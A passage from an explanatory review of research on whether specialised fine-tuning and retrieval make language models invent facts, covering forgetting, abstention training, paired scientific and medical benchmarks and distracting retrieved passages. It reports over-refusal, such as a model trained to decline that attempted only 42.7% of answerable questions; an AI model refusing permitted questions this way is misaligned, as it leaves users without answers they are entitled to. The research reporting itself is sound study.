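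This result comes from one model giving very short answers, and 50 passes is a lot of fine-tuning. Stopping early avoided nearly all the damage, but that doesn't work for a company that wants new facts in the weights, because the model hasn't learned most of them by then.

Fine-tuning on true facts can make a model less accurate even when the facts aren't new to it. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of a set of questions, all with true answers. The models trained on the lesser-known half scored 4 to 7 percentage points lower than the others, depending on the test. In a simulation where the model had seen every fact in pretraining, the gap was about 10 points.

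Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a very simple one-layer model. They measure how firmly it stores a fact, such as a person's occupation, by

S = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s)

Here φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors that represent the subject (the person) and the answer (the occupation), and W is the matrix that stores the associations between them. The model answers wrongly when the share of its attention on the person's name falls to d/S or below, where d is a constant. As that share falls, the model therefore gets facts with a low S wrong first. When a model trains on facts it has stored poorly, the name barely helps it predict the answer, so it learns to attend less to names and more to the type of question. Asked for somebody's occupation, it might then say "actor" because many people in its training text are actors.

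A developer who wants to improve a model's answers about obscure facts may get better results by training it on well-known facts than on obscure ones, which complicates the case for specialist fine-tuning.

### Why similar facts interfere

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in newer open models with up to 8 billion weights. In their main experiment, they trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained the model only on known facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%.

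They then looked for the cause by teaching the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on facts the model already knew had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. In a test with 10,000 facts and four types of name, it fell by 2.1 points with codes, 3.8 and 7.2 with increasingly realistic names, and 10.3 with fully realistic ones.

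If the weights had simply run out of room, the codes should have done as much harm as the names. The same is true if the model had merely picked up a habit of answering everything. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that similar names interfere with each other. In their simplified account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the model's score for "Milan is in Greece" by

η × ⟨u, u − ū⟩ × ⟨k₁, k₂⟩

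The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. The vector u stands for the answer "Greece", and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last term is the overlap between k₁ and k₂, the model's internal representations of Bergadena and Milan. If they don't overlap, the change is zero.

This finding is a problem for domain training. A new drug often has a name and uses much like those of older drugs, and a new ruling resembles earlier ones. If the finding carries over to such cases, the errors will be concentrated in the field the company wants the model to know.

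Defenders of specialised models can object that fine-tuning is the wrong way to add facts. Many researchers agree. In *Stick to What You Know*, for example, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) consider continued pretraining or retrieval better suited to it. Continued pretraining uses far more text and can repeat a fact in many wordings.

Continued pretraining can still damage what a model has already learned. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with birth years, death years, universities and subjects of study, and taught a small Qwen model about some of them. They then continued pretraining it on text in which every birth year was new. After a short run, its accuracy on the birth years it had already learned was 56%, compared with 66% for a model that saw only familiar ones. With ten times as much data,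 the figures were 13% and 82%. But the training text was strings of short questions and answers, whereas real continued pretraining uses articles on many subjects, so these figures can't be used to predict how much a medical model would lose.

### Whether a narrower model stays on topic

A model starts out narrow only if it is trained from scratch on one field. A medical model made by further training Llama keeps what Llama learned about cookery, football and Python. Specialising the weights also doesn't remove stray sentences, old conversation turns or stored memories from the prompt.

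Further training can even make a model bring up a new subject. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained models on 1,320 unusual texts, one at a time. After training on a text in which people associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". They measured this spread by how many times more probable the new word became in responses to prompts on the same theme. The spread was strong only if the word had been unlikely in its text before training, with a probability below about one in a thousand. Prompts about countries or jobs were much less likely to bring out a colour, though the training still had some effect.

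*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes a similar fault called frequency shock. After fine-tuning, a model outputs rare names too often if they appeared in the fine-tuning data, and common names too seldom if they were scarce in it.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals on random web text and compared their internal activity. The average difference over the first few tokens pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. When they amplified this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks, and one trained on false baking tips produced a cake recipe.

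Those answers needed artificial amplification, like Golden Gate Claude's remarks about the bridge, so they show a tendency that may never appear in ordinary answers. The 33 models were also extreme cases, trained to hold false beliefs or play guessing games. Training left weaker traces in more realistic domain models, which handled images as well as text, and ordinary chat training left almost none.

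Porwal and colleagues' software assistant, a real product, was wordy, but it wasn't bringing software into unrelated questions, since the questions were about the software. Its answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers. They contained more of the field's special terms per answer (2.4 against 1.6) but fewer per 100 words (about 2.7 against 3.3). There still appear to be no good counts of how often a medical or legal model brings up its own field uninvited.

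### What training can take away

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. Old and new knowledge share the same weights, so a change that improves predictions about contract law may worsen predictions about chemistry. Researchers have studied the problem since at least 1989. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) describes a sharp decline in general abilities as fine-tuned models become more expert in fields such as medicine, finance and law.

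The losses aren't always severe. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found little to moderate forgetting in Alibaba's coding and mathematics models after continued pretraining. The mathematics models forgot significantly more than the coding ones, and larger models forgot less. However, learning a field rarely made the models better at anything else.

In the experiments on new facts, models also forgot facts of the same kind as those they were learning, and they forgot more when the old and new facts were more similar. So even if a law firm doesn't need its model to know chemistry, training the model on new legal facts could make it forget legal facts it already knew.

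Training can also weaken a model's ability to decline questions it can't answer. *SEAT* (2025) tested Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which often declined questions about things it had never seen. These questions produced clearly different activity inside the model from questions it could answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on new material, the difference disappeared, and the model confidently answered questions it would previously have declined. This is a serious loss for a specialised assistant, which may know more about its field than before yet invent more because it no longer recognises the gaps in its knowledge.

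### How developers can limit the damage

The oldest remedy is replay, mixing general text into the new training data. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, finds that replay is widely used in continued pretraining and often effective. Replay also helps with off-topic material. Minder and colleagues found that adding one general document for every ten specialised ones greatly reduced the traces of the training subject, though one model then learned its intended material less well.

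The order of the training examples can also matter. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and saved the known ones, a fifth of the data, for the end. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well.

Replay needs suitable old data, which developers often don't have. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) offers a way to do without it, after tracing much of the forgetting to the part of the model that scores each possible next token. The damage was concentrated in tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. Adam, the usual training algorithm, changes a weight by

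step = η × m / (√v + ε)

where m is the average of the weight's recent gradients (the directions in which training pushes it), v is the average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant. For a token that hardly ever appears, √v is also tiny, so even faint gradients can produce large steps. Raising ε in this one part of the model removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. This should help most when the new text neglects much of the vocabulary, as when a model learns Korean, and less with English legal documents.

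Kaplan and colleagues have the best reply to the worry that learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. Their method, self-distillation, keeps a frozen copy of the model from an early stage of training and penalises the new version for predictions that differ from the copy's. The drop on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the method. On ordinary instruction data, the drop shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7. These were small models, but the result shows that the damage can be mostly avoided.

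Specialised training may also work better if it starts earlier. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models trained on the field's text during pretraining kept an advantage over models trained on it only afterwards, however much replay was used. This favours companies that can afford to pretrain a model over those that adapt a finished one.

Becker and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove unfamiliar facts from the fine-tuning data. Another model splits each training answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers every question twice. A claim stays if at least two of the questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. When they trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on the filtered answers and asked it for 500 biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 36% to 56%. Unsupported claims fell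 from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported ones fell by half, and refusals rose from 4 to 252. The method suits developers who want to teach a model how to answer, but not those who want to add knowledge, because it removes facts the model hasn't already learned.

### Teaching a specialised model to decline

A developer can keep the questions about facts the model doesn't know and change the answers to "I don't know", instead of deleting those facts from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues did this with the training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Extra training no longer lowered the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

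Very little training may be enough to change this behaviour. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) updated two Qwen3 models ten times on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem. The smaller model then declined to answer 72.5% of unanswerable PhD-level science questions, nearly triple its earlier rate. But spotting a question that nobody can answer is a different skill from recognising that one has never learned a particular drug dose.

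Training a model to decline questions can easily make it decline too many. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer from both retrieved documents and their own knowledge. Trust-Align 7B, which was trained to decline, declined 89.7% of the questions it should have, up from 57.0% for its base model. But it attempted only 42.7% of the questions it could have answered, and it was no more accurate on those it attempted.

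Reinforcement learning lets a developer directly set the balance between answering and declining, by scoring a model's answers and adjusting its weights to favour answers that score well. But rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, as most public tests do. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made the Tülu models worse at declining. Training for reasoning had the same effect in other models, even though it raised their accuracy.

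*Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore also rewards a model for declining to answer and for saying what information is missing. Its 3-billion-parameter model became more willing to decline in most subjects, including Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that rarely appears in pretraining text. In the DeclineCraft tests it still attempted at least 78.7% of the answerable questions, so it declined them less often than Trust-Align did at its worst. *PretrainRL* (2026) uses rewards during pretraining to strengthen facts that a more common association would otherwise displace.

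Neither of these is a medical or legal model, and the methods don't depend on a particular field. A developer can just as well reward restraint, replay old text or penalise drift when training a general model. These remedies make domain training safer, but they don't give a specialised model an advantage over a general one trained with them.

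## Specialised and general models compared

A medical chatbot may make fewer mistakes than a general one because it is newer or larger, rather than because of its medical training. A fair test compares each specialised model with its base model, the general model from which its developers made it. Both answer the same questions under the same settings, so the extra training is the main difference between them.

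Even then, the test measures the effect of the developer's whole training method, not just the effect of training on text from the specialist field. Further training also changes how much a model writes and how well it follows instructions, and both can affect its score.

### A paired test in five fields

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) introduced SciFactCheck, a test with 2,500 prompts, and ran it on 18 models. Seven were scientific models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and nine were open general models, including the base model of each scientific one. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar, served as reference points.

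Each prompt names a scientific concept, such as silver nanoparticles or hate speech, and asks for a 200-word paragraph, which the model writes from its own knowledge. A second prompt then asks for references that support the paragraph. There are 500 concepts from each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Most come from survey articles with more than 100 citations, and those in the humanities come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

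The researchers looked for three types of error. The first is a claim that no trustworthy source supports. Software splits each paragraph into claims and looks for support in the survey article or encyclopedia entry that the concept came from. A second score, VeriScore, uses Google results instead. It required a lot of computation, so the researchers used it for only eight models and three of the seven pairs.

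The second type is overclaiming, or stating something more strongly than the evidence allows. No ready-made measure existed, so Abu Ahmad and colleagues estimated it indirectly from how certain the wording sounds, on a scale from 1 to 6, and from the probability the model assigned to its own words.

The third type is a false reference. The software looks up each title in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and accepts it if a registered title is at least 90% similar. It doesn't check the authors, year or journal, so a real title with an invented author would pass.

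These are the medians for the two groups of open models:

| Measure | General models | Scientific models |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by the survey article | 0.667 | 0.632 |
| Claims supported by web pages (VeriScore) | 0.647 | 0.600 |
| Valid references | 0.182 | 0.000 |
| Certainty of the wording (1 to 6) | 4.837 | 4.869 |
| Average log probability per token | −0.125 | −0.154 |

The scientific models did worse than the general models on both measures of support and on references. Their median reference score was zero, so the software found none of the listed publications in at least half of their scored reference lists. Their answers also sounded slightly more certain, although the models assigned their own words a lower probability (typically about 86% per token, compared with 88% for the general models).

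Most of these differences are small. The general models averaged 0.15 standard deviations higher on claims supported by the survey article. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random paragraph from a general model would score higher than one from a scientific model about 54% of the time. All the differences are statistically significant, but even a tiny difference would be significant with 2,500 paragraphs per model.

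The group medians also aren't fully paired, because the general group includes two Llama 2 chat models with no scientific version in the test. Comparing the individual pairs is more informative.

### Results for the seven pairs

The table gives average scores, with the general model first in each pair of figures.

| General model → scientific model | Claims supported by the survey article | Valid references |
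|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM1.5 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM1.5 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 |

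The two SciTulu models did as well as their base models on supported claims, and the other five scientific models did worse than theirs. All seven scored lower than their base models on references.

SciLitLLM and S1-Base, the two families with continued pretraining, had the largest losses on supported claims. S1-Base trained on 170 million scientific documents. SciLitLLM trained on textbooks and journals mixed with RedPajama, a general collection that made up nearly half of the text. SciTulu and OpenScholar, which had only fine-tuning, lost about two points at most.

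This is some evidence against the view that continued pretraining is the safer way to add facts. It also shows that mixing in general text, the usual protection against forgetting, doesn't guarantee a good result. But the four families differ in many other ways, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of method, data and mixture.

The scientific models may even have had an advantage. Abu Ahmad and colleagues point out that these models are more likely to have been trained on the survey articles that the test uses as its answer key.

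As a group, the scientific models were less confident internally but more assertive in their wording than their base models, though only two of the seven pairs, S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B, showed both differences. The three scientific models with more than 8 billion weights gave their own words a higher probability than their base models did. Both SciLitLLM models used slightly less certain wording than their base models.

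### How the length of an answer affects the scores

VeriScore rewards a paragraph for containing many supported claims as well as for having a large share of its claims supported. If a paragraph makes n claims and S of them have support, its score is

score = 2S / (n + 19)

as long as S is no more than 19, which was the median number of claims per paragraph. A paragraph with 12 supported claims out of 18 scores 0.65. One with 8 out of 12 scores only 0.52, although two thirds of the claims have support in both.

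This matters because the scientific models didn't write the same amount as their base models. The average score and the average number of claims give a rough estimate of the share of claims that had support:

| General model → scientific model | VeriScore | Claims per paragraph | Estimated share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM1.5 7B | 0.594 → 0.549 | 17.1 → 14.4 | 63% → 64% |
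| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.604 → 0.629 | 17.8 → 19.2 | 62% → 63% |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.662 → 0.653 | 17.6 → 17.3 | 69% → 69% |

The differences almost disappear on this estimate. SciLitLLM lost points mainly because it wrote less, and OpenScholar gained them because it wrote more. The calculation uses averages and would be more exact with each paragraph's score, but it gives no sign that scientific training changed the rate of unsupported claims in these pairs.

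The score based on survey articles also penalises short answers, which may explain part of SciLitLLM's loss there. It can't explain the loss for S1-Base, whose paragraphs contained more claims than those of its base models. S1-Base may have lost because the software counts a true claim as unsupported if the survey article doesn't mention it, and a paragraph that makes 30 claims is more likely to go beyond what one article covers.

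The score for references is calculated the same way, with 5 in place of 19. A list of eight references, two of them real, scores 4/13, or 0.31. A list of two references, both real, scores 0.57, and a list of five real ones scores 1.

SciTulu 70B scored lower than Tulu 2 70B, but it also gave fewer references, with an average of 2.1 per paragraph compared with 5.1. The same rough calculation suggests that the two models invented similar shares of their references despite the difference in score. SciTulu 7B gave hardly any references of its own and often just repeated the two examples in the prompt, which the researchers didn't count.

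Some scientific models also failed much more often to return any usable references. S1-Base 32B returned none for 304 of the 2,500 prompts, compared with 3 for Qwen3 32B. The scoring gives an empty list no more credit than an invented one, a fault that Kalai and colleagues also found in most public tests.

S1-Base still looks worse after allowing for this. About three in ten of Qwen3 32B's references were real, compared with fewer than one in four of S1-Base 32B's. This is the study's clearest sign that a specialised model invents more than its base model.

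### How far to trust the automatic scores

To compare the software with human judgement, Abu Ahmad and colleagues had two volunteers in each field, all with at least a bachelor's degree in it, judge 958 claims from GPT-4o-mini and Sonar. When both volunteers thought a claim was worth checking, they agreed 72% of the time on whether it had support. Most claims had support, so many of those agreements would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.30, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

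The survey-article score agreed with the volunteers 61% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.05. VeriScore did better, at 69% and 0.27, but the volunteers had read the same web snippets that the software used. Those snippets weren't always good evidence either, since VeriScore drew on Facebook more often than any other website for arts and humanities.

The only measure of support available for all seven pairs barely agrees with human judgement. The better measure covers only three pairs and shows almost no difference once length is taken into account. The software that checks references is more reliable. It correctly classified 90% of the 115 references that a person looked up by hand.

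SciFactCheck is therefore good evidence that training on scientific text has not made these models more factual, although buyers might expect it to. It is weaker evidence that the training makes them less factual. Most of the models are small, so the results may not hold for a much larger model with the same training.

### Whether OpenScholar could search

OpenScholar complicates the comparison because its developers designed it to search a collection of scientific papers before answering. Abu Ahmad and colleagues list it as a retrieval-augmented model and suggest that retrieval explains its higher VeriScore. Yet they call their test closed-book, with no external context given to the models, and describe no search step.

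The OpenScholar model doesn't search for papers by itself. The developers' paper, *OpenScholar* (2024), releases the trained model and the collection of papers separately, and UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar* also lists the retriever and its index as separate parts. A researcher who loads only the model gets a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 that answers from its weights.

The reference scores suggest that OpenScholar's search was off in SciFactCheck. According to UW-Madison Data Science, the search ensures that all of OpenScholar's citations correspond to real sources, yet OpenScholar scored only 0.327 on references, lower than plain Llama 3.1. A working search of 45 million papers should have done far better. If the search was off, the two models can be fairly compared on their weights, and retrieval can't explain OpenScholar's higher VeriScore.

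### Medicine: MedGemma and its base model

The case for specialised training looks better in medicine. Google made MedGemma by training its open Gemma 3 models further on medical text and images. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) at Google compared the two in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. These are some of their results on text questions, as percentages correct:

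| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 52.4 | 64.1 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| MedXpertQA (text questions) | 11.6 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 25.7 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 70.2 | 71.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 77.8 | 70.8 | 93.8 | 96.5 |

MedGemma did better than Gemma on nearly every medical test, and Sellergren and colleagues report that it kept Gemma's general abilities. The gains on MedXpertQA are especially useful evidence because MedGemma's developers used none of that dataset, though they did use some MedQA data. MedGemma 27B also used extra computation when answering, which may account for part of its lead. The smaller MedGemma model lost seven points on college biology, so specialising a model can weaken even closely related knowledge.

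Exam scores measure how often a model chooses the right answer when it has to pick one. They don't show whether it would invent facts when answering freely, or decline to answer if given the option. Sellergren and colleagues therefore also had three physicians per question rate the small models' answers to open medical questions. The physicians judged 18.5% of Gemma's answers inaccurate and 15.4% of MedGemma's.

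This is the most direct evidence in favour of a specialised model, but the difference is small. The set had 130 questions, so three ratings each would make 390 per model, of which about 72 were negative for Gemma and 60 for MedGemma. Even if all the ratings were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. "Inaccurate" covers outdated information and copied errors as well as inventions. Sellergren and colleagues warn that physicians may rate the same answer differently.

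*MedHallu* (2025) tests whether a model can tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones, using 10,000 pairs of medical questions and answers. In an outside evaluation that Sellergren and colleagues cite, MedGemma 4B scored 0.50 on the hard questions, and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.09. The ability to spot a false answer should help a model avoid writing one, but a model can fail to use it, just as models often answer when they are unsure.

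*MedHallu* itself reports a less favourable result for specialised models. General models could outperform medically fine-tuned ones when the prompt included the relevant medical knowledge. The two findings are compatible, because medical training may help a small model that has to rely on its memory, while a general model that is good at reading comprehension needs it less when the facts are in the prompt.

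MedGemma's largest gains were in reading medical images. On a test with microscope images of tissue, accuracy rose from 37.1% for Gemma 3 4B to 69.8% for MedGemma 4B. On photographs of the retina, it rose from 14.4% to 64.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger general model, scored 42.7% on the tissue images and 27.7% on the retina photographs.

MedGemma had trained on other images from the same datasets, which helps its scores. But its scores still rose by 15.5 and 18.1 points on two sets of chest X-rays that it had not trained on. Specialised training probably helps most with material that is scarce in general training data, such as retinal scans. General models have already trained on medical facts from textbooks, journals and websites, so further training adds less.

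### Where the 76.6% and 51.3% come from

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, a review by Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), reports a much larger gap in the opposite direction. General models gave answers free of hallucination 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for medical models (both figures are group medians). Alshahrani and Behzad conclude that narrow fine-tuning can make models confabulate.

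The figures come from a 2025 preprint that compared seven general models with four medical ones. The test, Med-HALT, is mostly about text, although the review is about imaging. In some tasks, a model must reject nonsensical medical questions or identify when none of the listed answers is right. In others, it must give an article's title from its number in the PubMed database, which few people would expect a model to have memorised.

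The comparison didn't pair each medical model with a similar general one. The general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest at 87.6%. The medical group included MedGemma and older models built on Meta's Llama, such as PMC-LLaMA and the 13-billion-parameter MedAlpaca. Because the general models were mostly newer and larger, the 25-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

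Whether MedGemma counts as evidence for or against specialisation depends on the model it is compared with. Its scores in the preprint ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%, far below those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in Google's tests it outperformed Gemma 3, its own base model.

Alshahrani and Behzad give a p-value of 0.012 in one place and below 0.001 in another. The first is right. With seven models in one group and four in the other, there are 28 possible match-ups, and the general model did better in 27, which gives a p-value of 0.012. A win in all 28 would have given 0.006, the lowest possible value. The low p-value means that the two groups of models really did differ on the test, but it doesn't show why.

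Alshahrani and Behzad blame overfitting, in which a model learns a narrow set of medical texts so closely that it may answer from learned expectations rather than from the prompt. This is plausible, but the same gap would appear if the general models were better at reasoning. In the preprint, physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. If reasoning explains the gap, more medical text may not be what the weaker models needed most.

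The review also reports no statistically significant gap on questions like those of the US medical licensing exam, where the medical models scored 88.7% and the general ones 85.2%. *MedVH*, a test of models that read both images and text, similarly found that the medical models did better on standard medical tasks but hallucinated more than the general ones. Developers had fine-tuned those medical models on small datasets, so the result may not apply to MedGemma, whose image component was trained on millions of medical images with text. Still, a vendor's exam scores don't measure how often a model invents facts.

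### Choosing between products

Someone who only wants the most accurate product has no reason to compare a specialised model only with the general model it was built from. A hospital can choose Gemini 2.5 Pro over MedGemma even if medical training made MedGemma better than Gemma. On MedQA, MedGemma 27B scored 86.2%, which is impressive for its size, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.9%.

General models have also done well against medical AI products that doctors use. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two such products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, across medical benchmarks.

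Apparently covering the same study, heise online's *Medicine* reports that Google's AI Overview, which answers ordinary web searches, performed about as well as the medical systems. The researchers suspect that the leading general models benefit more from larger training sets and faster development than the medical systems do from specialisation. Physicians found no statistically significant difference in safety, but their comments often mentioned incomplete content and safety-relevant omissions in answers from OpenEvidence and AI Overview.

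These results are useful to a hospital, but they can't show whether training on medical text makes a model invent fewer facts, because the medical products may use models with no specialised training.

Privacy, cost and ease of adaptation are still good reasons to choose a small specialised model, even if it doesn't invent fewer facts than the best general one. A hospital can run an open model such as MedGemma on its own computers and keep patient data there. It can also train the model further for a single task, and Sellergren and colleagues found that MedGemma could be a better starting point than Gemma when training data were limited.

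### Off-topic material

None of these comparisons measures how often a specialised model brings unrelated material into an answer. SciFactCheck's score for supported claims might incidentally capture some of it, because the survey article would not support a true remark about another subject. But the software would count such remarks together with invented facts and with relevant claims that the article omits.

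The prompts also made it easier for every model to stay on topic. Each prompt named the field as well as the concept, because a term such as "knowledge transfer" means one thing in education and another in machine learning. Asking about knowledge transfer without naming a field might reveal a model's bias towards machine learning, but SciFactCheck did not test this.

The closest thing to a direct measure is the manual check of 115 references. The checker confirmed that 35 of the publications existed and judged that 10 of those, all in arts and humanities, had nothing to do with the concept. The references came from SciTulu 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which aren't a pair, and the published figures don't separate the two models. The figures show that a real reference can be off topic, but not whether scientific training makes this more common.

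## Errors that retrieved documents introduce

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model documents to read with each question, so a developer can supply new facts without training them into the model's weights. But the search may return passages that are off topic, or on topic but without the answer, and models often base false answers on them.

### How a search chooses passages

Before anyone asks a question, a typical system cuts the documents into chunks, turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers) and stores the vectors in a database, as *Mixture-of-PageRanks* (2024) describes. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages, most of them 100 words long. Cutting can separate a fact from its subject. For example, one passage may name the ball python, and the next may give the time its eggs take to hatch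 without naming the snake.

The vectors come from an encoder, a neural network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the program scores each passage d against the question q with the dot product:

s(q, d) = q · d

The dot product of two vectors is found by multiplying their first numbers, their second numbers and so on, then adding the results. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, one for how much a text is about ball pythons and one for how much it is about hatching. The question about python eggs might be (3, 2), a passage on what ball pythons eat (4, 0), and a general passage that mentions the hatching time (2, 2). The passages score 12 and 10, so the one on food ranks first. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with such a clear meaning, but a passage without the answer can still outrank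 one that has it. The encoder that Cuconasu and colleagues used averages over all the tokens in a passage, so one sentence with the answer may barely change the passage's vector.

Some systems then pass the highest-scoring passages to a reranker, a second model that scores them again and reorders them. The program places the top passages, perhaps five or ten, between the developer's instructions and the question.

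A passage can closely resemble a question without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error code its name. A passage explaining that a 404 error can come from a mistyped address or a deleted page is very relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

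Searching by words instead of vectors, as the older method BM25 does, doesn't solve this. In tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, BM25's top ten passages contained the answer for only 67% of the questions, compared with 61% for the encoder.

The model can also give a wrong answer when the search finds the right passage. Cuconasu and colleagues asked a model who owned the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. In the only passage in the prompt, Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian, but the model still answered "Han Solo".

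### Distracting passages

A distracting passage doesn't answer the question but draws the model towards a wrong answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how strongly a passage does this. They give a model the question q and one irrelevant passage p, and tell it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is

DE(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

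If the model has a 5% chance of declining, the passage scores 0.95. The score takes little computation because the software reads only one probability. It doesn't show whether the model's answer would be wrong, since the model might ignore the instruction and answer correctly from what it learned in training. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to compare passages for the same question.

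The irrelevant passages nearest the top of the search results were the most distracting on average, and those in the top five were even more distracting after reranking. Amiraz and colleagues think that whatever makes the search rank an irrelevant passage highly also makes the model likely to treat it as relevant. The comparison leaves out the relevant passages that a reranker also moves up, so it doesn't show that reranking is harmful overall.

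They then put a distracting passage next to one that did contain the answer. These are some of the results, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Answer passage only | With a weak distractor (DE below 0.2) | With a strong distractor (DE above 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
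| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |

Across seven models, a single strong distractor cost 6 to 11 points. The largest model lost the least, but it still lost almost 6.

Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write distracting passages. The most effective kind gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer. For a question about which film features the song "On the Road Again", one such passage described it as a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A small Falcon model answered with that film, although the prompt also contained a passage naming the right one, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

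They argue that the distracting effect is a property of the passage and depends little on the model, because different models ranked passages in much the same order. But this passage scored 1.00 for the small Falcon model and only 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Models may agree on which passages are more distracting and still differ greatly in how easily those passages mislead them.

### Filtering passages and training on bad ones

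A distracting passage can make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Llama 2 with 13 billion weights was asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The model correctly answered "Steve Burton" on its own, but got the question wrong after the search supplied a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who shares the character's first name but played a different character, Cooper.

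Yoran and colleagues tried filtering out irrelevant passages. The model answers twice, once with the passage and once without. A small second model then judges whether the first answer follows from the passage. If it doesn't, the system uses the answer given without the passage. With this filter, retrieval did not lower accuracy on any of their five tests, but it helped less where it had been useful.

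The filter was wrong in about half of the examined cases where it rejected a passage that had led to a correct answer. In at least a third of the rest, the model had correctly combined the passage with something it already knew, so the answer didn't follow from the passage alone.

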